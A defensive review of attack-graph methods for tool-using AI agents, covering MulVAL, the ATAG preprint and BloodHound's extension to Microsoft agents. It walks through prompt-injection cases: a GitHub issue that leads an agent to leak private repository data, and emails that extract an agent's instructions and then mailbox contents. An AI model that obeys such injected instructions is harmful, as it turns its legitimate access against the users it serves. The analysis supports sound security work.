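# Attack graph methods for finding multi-step compromise paths in tool-using agents

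## Attack graphs, tool-using agents and how an injected instruction becomes an action

An attack graph is a directed graph showing how conditions and attacker steps in a computer system combine to reach a goal, such as controlling a server or copying a confidential file. Security researchers began generating them by computer around the end of the 1990s for office networks, where an intruder who gets into one machine usually tries to reach others from it. More recently, some researchers have applied the method to AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out.

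An attacker can use a tool-using agent to do harm without breaking into a system. The attacker plants an instruction, called an indirect prompt injection, in a web page, email or file. The agent reads it during ordinary work and then uses its own legitimate access to do harm. In an attack graph, an attack path is a sequence of steps from an entry point to a goal. A path that starts with an injected instruction and ends with a harmful tool call is an injection-to-action chain. Researchers disagree about whether attack graphs can list these chains and rank them usefully for defenders. Much of the disagreement stems from how agents work and from what the inventors of attack graphs could assume about networks.

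### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop with other software. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes this loop in six steps. It starts with the developer's system prompt and the user's request. The agent may then fetch documents from a database, and the model may write out its reasoning about what to do. Next, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its input values. Ordinary software runs the call. The result is added as text to the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output, and the loop repeats.

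The survey *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives much the same picture, with a loop that runs until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses. The usual tools include a web browser, a shell for running code, file access, databases, and outside services for mail, payments or cloud computing. To use them, the agent holds credentials such as access tokens and database passwords. These credentials don't show why the agent made a call, so a service receives the same valid token whether the call came from the user's request or from a stranger's text.

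The model cannot reliably tell trusted text from untrusted text. A conventional program keeps its inputs in separate channels, but an agent puts the developer's prompt, the user's request and tool results into one context, and the tool results may contain text published by anyone. Separator marks show where each part begins, but the model still processes everything as a single sequence. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes agents vulnerable because no part of the sequence has enforceable authority over another, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. They describe hostile text as competing with the system prompt for attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it produces the next piece, and drawing weight away from that prompt.

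Better separation of instructions from data would not solve the problem either, because agents often have good reason to act on what they read. A user who asks an agent to install a project probably wants it to follow the project's configuration file. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks. They argue that many defences look effective mainly because the standard benchmarks omit them, so a defence can score well by suppressing whatever the agent retrieved.

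Dehghantanha concludes that operators should treat the model as an untrusted generator of code and assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

### The GitHub MCP exploit

In May 2025, two researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a case in which every link of such a chain is visible. It concerns GitHub, where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which agents discover and call external tools, and GitHub's MCP server turns an agent's tool calls into operations on GitHub. In the demonstration, the user had connected that server to Claude Desktop, an application for Anthropic's Claude models, and was running Claude 4 Opus.

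Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. The attacker filed one that contained an instruction and did nothing else. Later, the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, and the model produced a tool call to get them. The MCP server fetched the issues from GitHub and returned their text, including the attacker's instruction. That text entered the model's context next to the user's request.

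From there the model made further tool calls, some of which requested data from the user's private repositories. The server returned the data because it works on the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The model then used the server to put that data in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone, including the attacker, could read it. The leaked data included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

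No component had malfunctioned. Invariant Labs says the attack works even with fully trusted tools, and that GitHub alone cannot fix it with a server-side patch because the weakness lies in how the components fit together. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also described it as an architectural issue, one that developers can avoid by checking and approving what the agent does. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users switch to "always allow" and stop reviewing the calls.

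This shows only that the attack is possible. The researchers worked on demonstration repositories, and their post promotes their company's own scanner and guardrail product. They give no attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which an attack reaches its goal against a given model and setup. They also claim that the problem affects any agent on this server, whatever the model, though the experiments they describe used one application and one model. The architectural argument makes it plausible that the route exists for other models, but the post doesn't establish how often those models would take it.

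GitHub (2025) addressed part of the problem that August by scanning MCP tool calls on public repositories for credentials. The scan blocks one kind of data that a chain like this could leak. Invariant's demonstration leaked a salary, which is not a credential, so the scan presumably would not have stopped it.

### From whole states to single conditions

The harm came from combining the parts of that setup, each of which passes inspection on its own. Public issues are supposed to be public, the server carried out valid calls, and the account was the user's own.

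Phillips and Swiler made the same complaint about computer networks in their 1998 paper, *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. Scanners then checked each machine against what Phillips and Swiler called a "laundry list" of weaknesses, but did not identify which weaknesses could combine into a more serious attack. Their system takes three inputs: templates of generic attack steps, a configuration file for the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. In their worked example, the generator works backward from the goal. It looks for any template whose last step produces the goal, then repeats the search for whatever that template requires, until it reaches something the attacker can already do. They credit the basic idea of an attack graph to their colleague Fred Cohen, and admit that they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

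Each node in Phillips and Swiler's graph represents a stage of the whole attack: which machines the attacker has reached, with what level of access, and what the attacker has changed so far. An edge links two nodes and represents a single action that moves the attack from one stage to another. Phillips and Swiler also allow an "unwitting assistant", such as an employee who runs a booby-trapped program, to take that action in the attacker's place. An agent acting on an injected issue fits that role rather well.

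Sheyner and colleagues defined attack graphs exactly in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). In their definition, an attack graph is a tuple *G* = (*S*, *τ*, *S*₀, *S*ₛ), where *S* is a set of states, *τ* records which state can follow which, *S*₀ is the set of starting states, and *S*ₛ is the set of states in which the intruder has succeeded. Each attack step has preconditions and effects, some on the intruder's knowledge and privileges and some on the network. Sheyner and colleagues searched for attacks with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. A model checker ordinarily returns one counterexample, but they modified theirs to return all of them as a graph. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing define an attack graph as a compact representation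 of all the paths that end with the intruder achieving their goal.

Both are state graphs, in which each node describes the entire situation. If *n* separate conditions can each be true or false, the graph can have up to 2ⁿ nodes. The first example in the 2002 paper, with two target machines and four kinds of attack step, had 101 reachable states. Adding two more machines, four more kinds of step and some extra vulnerabilities increased the number of reachable states to 6,190.

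An attribute graph avoids this by giving each condition its own node. One node might represent "the attacker can run code on the web server", without describing the rest of the network. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik used this approach in 2002, and Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, knew of no earlier research algorithm that scaled better with network size. This efficiency depends on monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses a capability after gaining it.

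### Reading a rule aloud

The longest-lasting version of the attribute graph comes from *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), a tool for finding policy violations in networks. MulVAL does its whole analysis in Datalog, a small logic language. The analysis takes facts about the system as given, such as that the program `httpd` runs on the machine `webServer` under the user name `apache` and listens on port 80. Scanning tools supply most of the facts, and administrators add some by hand. Interaction rules define which facts and earlier steps together make a further attacker step possible.

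The rule for a remote break-in has three conditions in the form that Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, print. Its conclusion is `execCode(Attacker, Host, User)`, and in plain words it goes like this. An attacker can run any code on a machine with a certain user's rights if:

- a program on that machine offers a network service and runs under that user;
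- the program has a vulnerability that someone can exploit from a distance to gain privileges;
- the attacker can reach that service over the network.

Words with a capital letter are variables, so the one rule covers every machine and every program. (The 2005 paper has a five-condition version, which splits the vulnerability into two facts and adds that the attacker must be malicious.)

Another rule usually derives the third condition. Under this rule, an attacker who can run code on one machine can reach whatever the network allows that machine to reach. If machine A can reach machine B, breaking into A gives the attacker network access to B, which may satisfy the break-in rule for B, and so on. The engine applies the rules until nothing new follows, combining single steps into multi-step attacks. MulVAL had 24 rules in 2005. They describe general methods of attack, while individual bugs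 are stored as facts, so a newly reported bug normally changes only the facts.

Ou and colleagues showed in 2006 how to record each application of a rule and assemble the records into what they call a logical attack graph. They define it as a tuple (*N*ᵣ, *N*ₚ, *N*_d, *E*, *L*, *G*). *N*ₚ contains the primitive facts, which come from the input. *N*_d contains the derived facts, which the rules produced, and the goal *G* is one of these. *N*ᵣ contains the derivation nodes, one for each application of a rule. *E* is the set of edges, and *L* labels each node with its fact or its rule. Every edge connects a fact and a derivation node.

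A derivation node is an AND node, which means every condition beneath it must hold. A derived fact is an OR node, for which any one derivation is enough. In the paper's example, the attacker can alter files on a file server either by exploiting a bug in a program there or by taking advantage of a careless file-sharing setting, so the goal is an OR node with two branches. Each branch is an AND node with its own conditions, and both depend on the same earlier step, control of the web server. The arrows run from the goal back to its causes, so each one means "depends on".

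The GitHub case would have a similar graph. The leak needs the injected text in the model's context, a credential that opens the private repositories, and a tool that writes somewhere the attacker can read. These conditions belong under an AND node, so removing any one stops this chain. A second tool that could also send data out would add an OR node.

MulVAL's engine is still in use. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) retains it for penetration testing.

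### Listing, ranking and cutting

Defenders ask three different things of an attack graph, and success at one of them does not carry over to the others.

Users of an attack graph may want it to list every path. The 2002 paper proves that an execution of the model violates the security property if and only if it appears in the graph. That guarantee covers only what is in the model. Lippmann and Ingols give an example of this limit in their review of Topological Vulnerability Analysis, a tool that built on Ammann's algorithm. According to its graph, an administrator could protect an internal machine by deleting one file-copying program from the web server in front of it. The graph listed every path in the model, but the advice was wrong because an attacker who controls that server has many other ways to move a file, and nobody had put them into the model.

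To rank attack paths, Phillips and Swiler give each edge a probability of success, an average time or a cost to the attacker. If the steps succeed independently, a path with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ succeeds with probability *p*₁ × … × *p*ₖ. The path most likely to succeed is then the one with the smallest sum of −log *p*ᵢ, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find. Because they did not fully trust these numbers, Phillips and Swiler recommend computing all the near-best paths and looking for edges that many of them share.

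The remaining task is to choose which attack steps to block. The 2002 paper defines a critical set as a group of attack steps whose removal prevents the intruder from reaching the goal. In its small example, the intruder needed three of the four kinds of step, so blocking any one of those three would have been enough. Finding the smallest critical set is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly on every large graph. The paper also compares defences by their effect on the intruder's chance of getting through undetected, which started at 0.2. A monitor on the traffic between the two target machines reduced it to 0.025, while a detector on the second machine reduced it only to 0.16. The paper acknowledges that the detection probabilities behind these figures were arbitrary, so the figures illustrate the calculation but are not evidence of how well real monitors work.

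The most convincing practical result in the early work also concerns cutting attack paths. In 2005, Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the workstations, but only one led to a policy violation. Exploiting the other three required an account on the machine, and only trusted people had accounts. The administrators patched the one and could leave the others alone, which spared them a reboot. This was a single small network, but the administrators could not have learned which vulnerability to patch from a plain list of the four.

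Invariant's main recommendation for GitHub is a runtime rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. This is also a cut, although it didn't come from an attack graph in the sense above. It removes the link between reading the public issue and reading the private code, but it doesn't remove the injection itself.

### The deterministic assumption

If the conditions of a Datalog rule are true, its conclusion is always true. Applied to attacks, this becomes the deterministic assumption that a step will succeed if its preconditions hold.

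That is a fair and cautious approximation for a known software bug, but MulVAL also applies it to people. One of its rules concludes that an attacker who can modify the programs in a user's directory gains that user's rights. Ou and colleagues explain that the user "might then execute" the altered program, though the rule treats this as certain. This matters little on a network, since users run their programs sooner or later and the attacker can wait.

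An injection-to-action chain always contains a step with an uncertain outcome, when the injected text is in the context and the model has yet to produce a tool call. The model may act on the text in one run and ignore it in the next, and changing the model or the wording of the system prompt may change how likely it is to act. A deterministic attack graph includes the edge regardless of that likelihood. Dehghantanha's advice to operators that the model *may* follow a malicious instruction comes close to endorsing this as a worst-case assumption, but a defender with forty paths and time to fix five would also want to know how likely each path is to succeed. Some attack graphs can represent this, and Phillips and Swiler put probabilities on their edges from the start.

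Researchers who apply this kind of analysis to agents have taken four approaches. Some keep the logic and write new interaction rules for agents, as *ATAG* (2025) does with MulVAL. Others map only identities and permissions and leave out the model's behaviour. A third group assumes that any combination of tools can occur and flags every combination that could cause harm. A fourth drops the deterministic assumption and assigns probabilities to the steps. These researchers disagree with each other and with their critics about whether anyone can compute and list all the paths in a system with many tools, and whether a model that nobody can fully predict will carry out a path in the graph. A more practical disagreement is whether ranked paths guide a defender better than a reference monitor, a component that checks every tool call against a policy before it runs.

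## The case for logical attack graphs written as rules

MulVAL's original rules cover machines, accounts and buggy programs, but an AI agent can do harm without any bug. In *ATAG*, a June 2025 preprint, Parth Gandhi and six colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev keep MulVAL's engine and write new facts and interaction rules for applications made of several agents. Each agent has one job and passes its output to another agent. The resulting graphs show agents and the handovers between them in place of machines and network connections.

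### Modules, facts and a database of weaknesses

ATAG has four modules. The Agent Modeler takes a description of the application and lists its agents, the links between them, and the agents that interact with the outside world. The Vulnerability Mapper looks up each agent's language model in a database of known attacks. The Attack Graph Generator runs MulVAL on the facts from the first two modules and the new rules. The Attack Graph Analyzer then lists the attack paths and scores them.

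Gandhi and colleagues call the process semi-automated. They don't explain how the Agent Modeler gets from a description to facts, so a person presumably writes at least some of them. There are nine kinds of fact:

| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent` | This agent receives the user's input |
| `outputAgent` | This agent delivers the final result, as text or as an action |
| `execCode` | This agent has this tool |
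| `hacl` | One agent communicates directly with another |
| `dataFlow` | One agent's data reaches another indirectly, for example through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | This agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or mail server |
| `llmEngine` | This agent runs on this language model |
| `vulExists` | This language model is open to this attack |
| `missingGuardrail` | This agent lacks this protection, such as a filter on its input |

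The tool fact, `execCode`, has no effect on the analysis. It doesn't appear in any of the preprint's nine rules or in the fact lists for the two test applications. Tools affect the analysis only through `externalInteraction`, so it can't distinguish an agent that can delete local files from one that can't. This is a surprising gap in a method for analyzing agents, since agents are dangerous because of their tools.

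The weaknesses come from the LLM Vulnerability Database (LVD), which the team started from scratch because language models had no equivalent of CVE, the public catalogue of known bugs that MulVAL can rely on for ordinary software. Each record gives the attack's name, the model version it worked on, the kinds of tools the model had, the severity, the source, and the success rate if the source reports one. It also places the attack in two existing classifications, one from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, and one from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One record covers an attack on Llama 3 Instruct 8B through a poisoned document in the collection the model searches, with a success rate of 64%.

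At publication the LVD had 44 records on 37 model versions, barely more than one each. The records came from three papers and the team's own attacks. The team lists the same three papers on the database's public page, atag2025's *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, where it also invites other researchers to add records.

### The trip planner, rule by rule

The simpler of the two test applications plans holidays using three agents that run in sequence. The city-selection agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request. The travel-research agent looks up hotels, sights and restaurants. The itinerary agent turns the findings into a plan. All three run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

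The attacker adds an instruction to the travel request that directs the research to a website the attacker controls. The city-selection agent passes the instruction along. The travel-research agent visits the site, which contains hidden instructions and false recommendations, and puts the recommendations into its city guide. The itinerary agent then sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose.

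Gandhi and colleagues model this with three rules. Each rule requires four facts, and the second and third also require the conclusion of the previous rule.

1. **The city-selection agent is vulnerable to prompt injection** if it receives the user's input, runs on GPT-4o-mini, and has no input filter, and if GPT-4o-mini is open to an attack called malicious link injection.
2. **The travel-research agent is vulnerable to excessive agency**, OWASP's term for an agent that can do more than its job requires. This needs the conclusion about the city-selection agent and a direct link from that agent. The travel-research agent must also be able to reach the internet and run on GPT-4o-mini, and the model must be open to "malicious external interaction".
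3. **The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation** if the travel-research agent is vulnerable to excessive agency and passes its output on. The itinerary agent must also deliver the final result and run on GPT-4o-mini, and the model must be open to "malicious content retrieval".

The graph has 18 nodes: twelve facts, three rule applications, and three conclusions. Its only path depends on all twelve facts, so a developer can break it by removing any one of them. The developer can't repair GPT-4o-mini, but can put a filter on the city-selection agent or restrict the travel-research agent's web access.

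The path ends in bad advice, though. Strictly speaking, it isn't an injection-to-action chain, because no harmful tool call comes at the end.

### The email responder

The other application comes closer. It answers important emails automatically, using an orchestrator that delegates work to four agents. The fetcher retrieves the mail, the categorizer sorts it, the prioritizer decides what is urgent, and the drafter writes and sends replies.

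The attacker first sends an email that gets the categorizer to reveal its instructions. The drafter includes them in its reply, and the attacker learns from them how the application works. A later email gets the drafter to search the mailbox for confidential messages and send back extracts. The drafter already has permission to search the mailbox and send mail, so the attacker doesn't need to steal credentials.

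Six rules cover this attack, each with its own conclusion. The first two conclusions are that the orchestrator suffers a prompt injection and that the fetcher retrieves malicious mail. The next two are that the categorizer gives in to pressure and that it miscategorizes mail, and the last two are that the drafter leaks instructions and that it leaks data. Unlike the trip planner's graph, this one branches and rejoins. Gandhi and colleagues generalize from this difference that in a sequence of agents each compromise enables the next, while a hierarchy may offer an attacker several paths and goals.

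### How ATAG lists and scores paths

To list the paths, ATAG starts with the rules that don't depend on an earlier conclusion and treats each as a one-step path. It then extends each path with every rule that uses the path's last conclusion, copying the path when there is more than one such rule. A path is complete when no further rule uses its last conclusion.

ATAG produces two kinds of score. The first, for single agents, multiplies the agent's number of interactions by the attack success rate in the database. The number of interactions is a crude proxy for the harm a compromise could do. In the published model of the email responder, the drafter sends the confidential data to the attacker, but it has three interactions, while the orchestrator and the categorizer have four each. The success rate can't correct this, because all the agents run on the same language model.

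The other score is for paths. For a conclusion *g* that ATAG reaches by a rule *r*, the score is

risk(*g*) = *s*(*r*) × ∏ ASR(*v*) × ∏ risk(*h*)

Here *s*(*r*) is the rule's own score, which ATAG reads from the rule file. ASR(*v*) is the attack success rate for each weakness *v* among the rule's conditions, and risk(*h*) is the score of each earlier conclusion *h* that the rule depends on. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, ATAG uses the highest-scoring one. The score of the final conclusion is the score of the whole path.

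For the trip planner, this comes to *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ × *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃, where the *a*'s are the success rates of the three attacks on GPT-4o-mini. In a made-up example where each attack works 60% of the time and every rule has a score of 1, the path would score 0.216. Gandhi and colleagues give no path scores for either application, so readers can't judge whether the ranking is sensible.

Applying the listing procedure by hand to the email responder's rules gives four paths from the orchestrator to the data leak, the shortest with two steps. None is a complete attack, because the data-leakage rule needs the failures on all the branches together. All four also get the same score because they end in the same conclusion, so sorting them by score doesn't help a defender decide which to deal with first.

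The formula also counts some steps more than once. The rules for the orchestrator, the fetcher and the categorizer all include the same weakness, the model's readiness to ignore its context. Because the branches share these early steps, the success rate for that weakness is multiplied into the final product seven times instead of three. At a rate of 90%, it contributes a factor of 0.48 instead of 0.73, so a branching attack looks less likely than it is. Even without the repetition, multiplying assumes that the steps are independent, which *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) rejects for agents.

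Missing data makes the problem worse. The team itself carried out the instruction-leaking attack on the email responder, but the database lists its success rate as "NA", and the score for the data leak depends on that rate.

### Why write the analysis as rules?

The best argument for ATAG is that its rules can express how a weakness combines with what other agents can do, and this argument doesn't depend on ATAG's scores. Existing risk lists for language models name weaknesses one at a time, and Phillips and Swiler made the same complaint about network scanners in 1998. The trip planner's missing input filter looks minor on its own, but it matters because the next agent can browse the web and the one after that writes what the user reads.

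Gandhi and colleagues chose MulVAL mainly because it is easy to extend. They cite a 2013 comparison of seven academic and commercial tools, which found MulVAL the most extendable and scalable. Researchers, including some of the ATAG team, had already applied it to cloud systems, software containers and 5G networks. To adapt it to agents, the team wrote new facts and rules without changing the engine. Users can add rules for attacks the team didn't cover.

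The output is also easy to check. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025), which applies MulVAL to software supply chains, points out that the derivations show exactly which facts and rules lead to a compromise. A developer who doubts a step in the trip planner's graph can look at its conditions and find any that are wrong. That is much harder with a risk score from a language model or a scanner warning that comes without an explanation.

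The claim that rules can be reused is the weakest of these. Unlike MulVAL's general rules, ATAG's contain the names of particular attacks. The prompt-injection rule for the trip planner requires malicious link injection, and the email responder has a separate version that requires context ignoring. An agent whose model is vulnerable to a third kind of injection would satisfy neither rule, even if that vulnerability were recorded, so someone would have to write another rule. The vocabulary of agents, links and guardrails carries over between applications, but the attack rules mostly don't.

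### Rules that reproduce their own scenarios

Gandhi and colleagues treat it as validation that ATAG "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths", but they had written the rules for those same attacks. The trip planner's three rules correspond to the three steps of the attack on it, and the email responder's six rules follow the attack there almost as closely. The case studies show that MulVAL's language can express such attacks. A real test would apply finished rules to an application that their writers had never seen, and compare the resulting paths with those that independent attackers find. The preprint has no such test, so it gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

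Fitting the rules to the story can also mislead defenders. The data-leakage rule requires that the drafter has already leaked its instructions, because the attacker did things in that order. The graph therefore implies that protecting the instructions would also protect the confidential mail, which seems unlikely. The leaked instructions helped the attacker write the later email, but another attacker might guess well enough without them. Lippmann and Ingols criticised the same kind of error in the advice to delete one file-copying program.

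The rules also limit where an attack can begin, which is a more serious problem for indirect prompt injection. Both versions of the prompt-injection rule apply only to an agent that receives the user's input, and every other rule depends on one of them. But an indirect injection can occur when the user has typed nothing unusual. If the travel-research agent came across a malicious page during an ordinary search, the printed rules would not derive an attack.

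The model of the trip planner includes the relevant fact, that data flows from the internet into the travel-research agent. It is the only one of the thirteen facts the team supplied that the graph doesn't use.

This affects the email responder too. The malicious text gets in through the mailbox, but the graph starts with prompt injection in the orchestrator, which takes the user's request to handle the day's mail. Adding an input filter to the orchestrator would remove every path from the graph, but it would stop the attack only if the filter also inspected the emails. `missingGuardrail` doesn't distinguish a filter that inspects them from one that checks only the user's request. More rules could presumably fix this, but the published ones leave out the most ordinary form of the attack that defenders of tool-using agents worry about.

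### Yes-or-no weaknesses

In Datalog a fact is either present or absent, so `vulExists` treats a model that falls for an attack once in a hundred attempts the same as one that falls for it every time. The success rate is used only later, in scoring. The deterministic assumption applies here too, though it fits this step in the chain least well.

The rules also treat input filters as either present or absent, so a weak filter removes an attack path as completely as a strong one. This is dangerous because the graph can omit an attack that would get past the filter, whereas a worst-case analysis is supposed to include even attacks that may not work. None of the printed rules considers filters on an agent's output, so adding one would not change the graph.

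An incomplete database causes a similar error. Datalog assumes that anything not stated is false. If the LVD has no record for a model, the Vulnerability Mapper produces no `vulExists` facts for it, and without those facts none of ATAG's rules can apply. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a model released last week would therefore empty the graph, even if the new model were no safer. Developers replace models often, and Gandhi and colleagues identify each record partly by model version, so each new release starts with no records.

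The existing records may describe attacks under different conditions from those agents face. The team acknowledges that most papers introducing attacks study a language model on its own, so it added attacks on models connected to outside services. The sample record on atag2025's page gives a success rate of about 95% for an attacker who can see the model's output probabilities and use them to refine a prompt over many attempts. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits for an agent to read it usually gets no such feedback. The `vulExists` fact also leaves out the tools and permissions that the database records, so every agent on the same model is assigned the same weaknesses, whatever its system prompt or job.

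Both applications used the crewAI software framework and ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini. The case studies therefore don't compare models, although that is the purpose of a database organised by model version. The preprint shows that both attacks can work, but it doesn't report how often either succeeded over repeated trials.

The printed facts also contain mistakes. Datalog treats different spellings as different things, but the travel-research agent appears as both `travelResearch` and `travelRsrch`, and the itinerary agent also has two spellings. With the facts as printed, the prompt-injection rule would apply, but the attack would go no further. In the email responder, the rule for fetching mail has the agent's name in a different position from the corresponding fact. The team's own files presumably match, since the graphs in the preprint are complete. But a typing mistake like these could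 remove a real attack path without producing an error message, leaving a defender falsely reassured.

### Scale, and what came after

*ATAG* has no limitations section and reports no running times. Its conclusion lists three tasks for future work: testing how ATAG scales to larger and more complex applications, expanding the database, and automating the choice of defences from the critical paths. The largest system in the preprint has five agents, and the rules don't represent tools, so the preprint doesn't support claims about applications with dozens of agents or hundreds of tools.

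The team presented the work at AsiaCCS, a computer security conference whose *Full Program* (2026) lists it for 3 June 2026. The abstract of the conference version of *ATAG* mentions three applications instead of two. A third case is welcome, but it tests the rules only if the team wrote them before seeing the attack.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the inputs to such an analysis, and has not extended ATAG's rules. *AgentFlow* (July 2026) extracts a graph from an agent program's code, recording which components belong to each agent, how data moves and in what order things can run. A query then searches for cases in which text from a prompt could influence a sensitive tool call. It requires that the text can reach the agent's context, that the agent can invoke the tool, and that the context can affect the values the agent passes to the tool. This works much like an interaction rule,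 except that the tool is part of the condition and the facts come from the program, so nobody has to write them by hand.

*AgentLens* (November 2026) also starts from source code and configuration files. It adds some weaknesses from public reports and vulnerability databases, as ATAG does, and finds others by scanning the particular agent. The scan uses conventional code-analysis tools and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with ten sets of instructions based on an OWASP list of risks for agents. Scanning avoids one of ATAG's main problems, since a weakness can belong to a specific piece of the application and doesn't have to apply to every agent on the same model. *AgentLens* also extracts the guardrails from the agent's code.

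Automating the rules themselves is harder. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) converts written reports of real attacks into Datalog-style rules, which experts have traditionally done by hand. Rules from such reports would at least not come from the same people who design the test. However, the method covers cyberattacks in general, and reports can supply rules only for attacks that someone has already described. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* leaves the accuracy of automatically generated MulVAL rules for later study. Until someone measures it, a person has to check each generated rule, because a single wrong condition can hide a path as easily as a misspelled name can.

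## The case for mapping identities and permissions only

ATAG's graphs depend on claims about how language models behave, such as that GPT-4o-mini is vulnerable to a certain attack. Some security companies instead map only who can use or change each agent, which account it acts under, and what that account can reach. Software can often read this information directly from configuration settings. One of these companies, SpecterOps, announced a detailed version of this approach for Microsoft's agents in July 2026. It extends BloodHound, a tool that has mapped attack paths through office networks since 2016.

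### How BloodHound draws an edge

BloodHound began with Active Directory, the Microsoft service that records the users, computers and groups on a Windows network and their permissions over one another. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) traces the idea of graphing Active Directory to a 2009 paper by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, which described an "identity snowball attack" in which an intruder uses one compromised account to gain control of others.

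*BloodHound Graph Design* (Robbins, 2016) sets out the original edges, which represent group memberships, administrator rights and logon sessions. Suppose Alice belongs to the help-desk group, that group administers a laptop, and a senior administrator is logged on to the laptop. BloodHound draws edges from Alice to the group, from the group to the laptop, and from the laptop to the senior administrator. The last edge points to the senior administrator because anyone who fully controls a Windows computer can impersonate the people logged on to it.

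A BloodHound path is a simple chain, without MulVAL's AND nodes. If an attack needs several conditions at once, BloodHound checks them in advance and adds one edge when all of them hold. *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (Robbins, 2025) gives the example of a user with the Application Administrator role in Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity service. BloodHound checks what the role permits and which part of the organisation it covers, then draws an edge from the user to each application account in that part. The edge predicts that Entra would let the user add a new credential to the account.

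Such predictions are possible because Entra applies fixed rules to known settings. Nobody can predict a language model's response to a malicious email in the same way, which is the best reason to keep the two kinds of claim separate.

### What the agent extension contains

*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes the extension and lists what it covered at release. Shamir heads research and development at SpecterOps. In the table, a "connection" is a stored login that an agent or workflow uses to reach another service.

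| Microsoft product | In the graph at release | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own accounts | Agent identities; the blueprints that control them; owners and administrators; links to existing Entra accounts | None named |
| Copilot Studio, where employees build agents | Agents and owners; who may invoke an agent; when it uses its maker's credentials; its connections and workflows | Sharing of connections |
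| Power Automate, which runs workflows called flows | Flows; flows that start other flows; the connections they use | The identities that connections give access to; people with permission only to run a flow |
| Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building agents | Projects; roles that cover a whole account | Agents and their identities; connections inside projects; project-level roles; links between agents; several kinds of data access |

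The missing parts include some of the situations Shamir uses to justify the extension. In one, an agent starts a flow, which starts a second flow that runs under somebody else's login. The graph can show both flows and the second one's connection, but it has no edge from a connection to the identity behind it, so the path apparently stops before it reaches that person's identity. Shamir also mentions MCP servers as a way to influence agents, but they aren't on the list of what the extension models.

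### Borrowing the maker's access

The most important new edge is `AZAgent_ActsAs`, which links an agent to the account whose access it uses. A Copilot Studio agent can connect to other services with the credentials of either its user or its maker, the employee who set it up. In Shamir's main example, a junior employee is allowed to use an agent that runs with its maker's credentials, which gives the employee a path through the agent and the maker's account to sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

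Azure receives a valid request from the maker's account, with no indication that the junior employee prompted it. Each setting is reasonable by itself, because the employee is supposed to use the agent and the maker needs the Azure access for work.

This path doesn't require an injection, since the employee, or an outsider who has stolen the employee's password, may only have to ask the agent. Someone with permission to edit the agent can do even more, because they can change its instructions and tools while it continues to use the maker's credentials.

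The arrangement seems common. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio uses the creator's credentials by default. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* calls this an anti-pattern. According to Shamir, Microsoft has added controls that let administrators restrict it.

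### Public agents

A maker can also publish an agent that anyone with the link can use without logging in. If that agent uses the maker's credentials, an anonymous user may be able to reach resources that normally require a login. Shamir calls this an anonymous-to-authenticated bridge.

An agent that has a public link and uses its maker's connection violates what Microsoft calls the clean source principle, which requires anything a secure system depends on to be as trustworthy as the system itself. The security of the maker's account depends on an agent that takes requests from anyone. One team may have approved the public link and another the connection, without either team seeing both.

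Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) also warns that mis-sharing and weak authentication open new paths to identities and data. It lists ten agent risks with queries to find them, including one for agents with MCP tools and one for agents whose owners' accounts are disabled. These queries can find risky agents, but they don't show what an attacker could reach through them, as a graph does.

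### One blueprint, up to 250 agents per organisation

Entra Agent ID separates an agent's credentials from its permissions. The credentials belong to a blueprint, which is a template an organisation uses to create agent identities. Each agent identity has its own permissions. To act as an agent identity, software logs in with the blueprint's credential and exchanges the resulting token for one that belongs to that identity.

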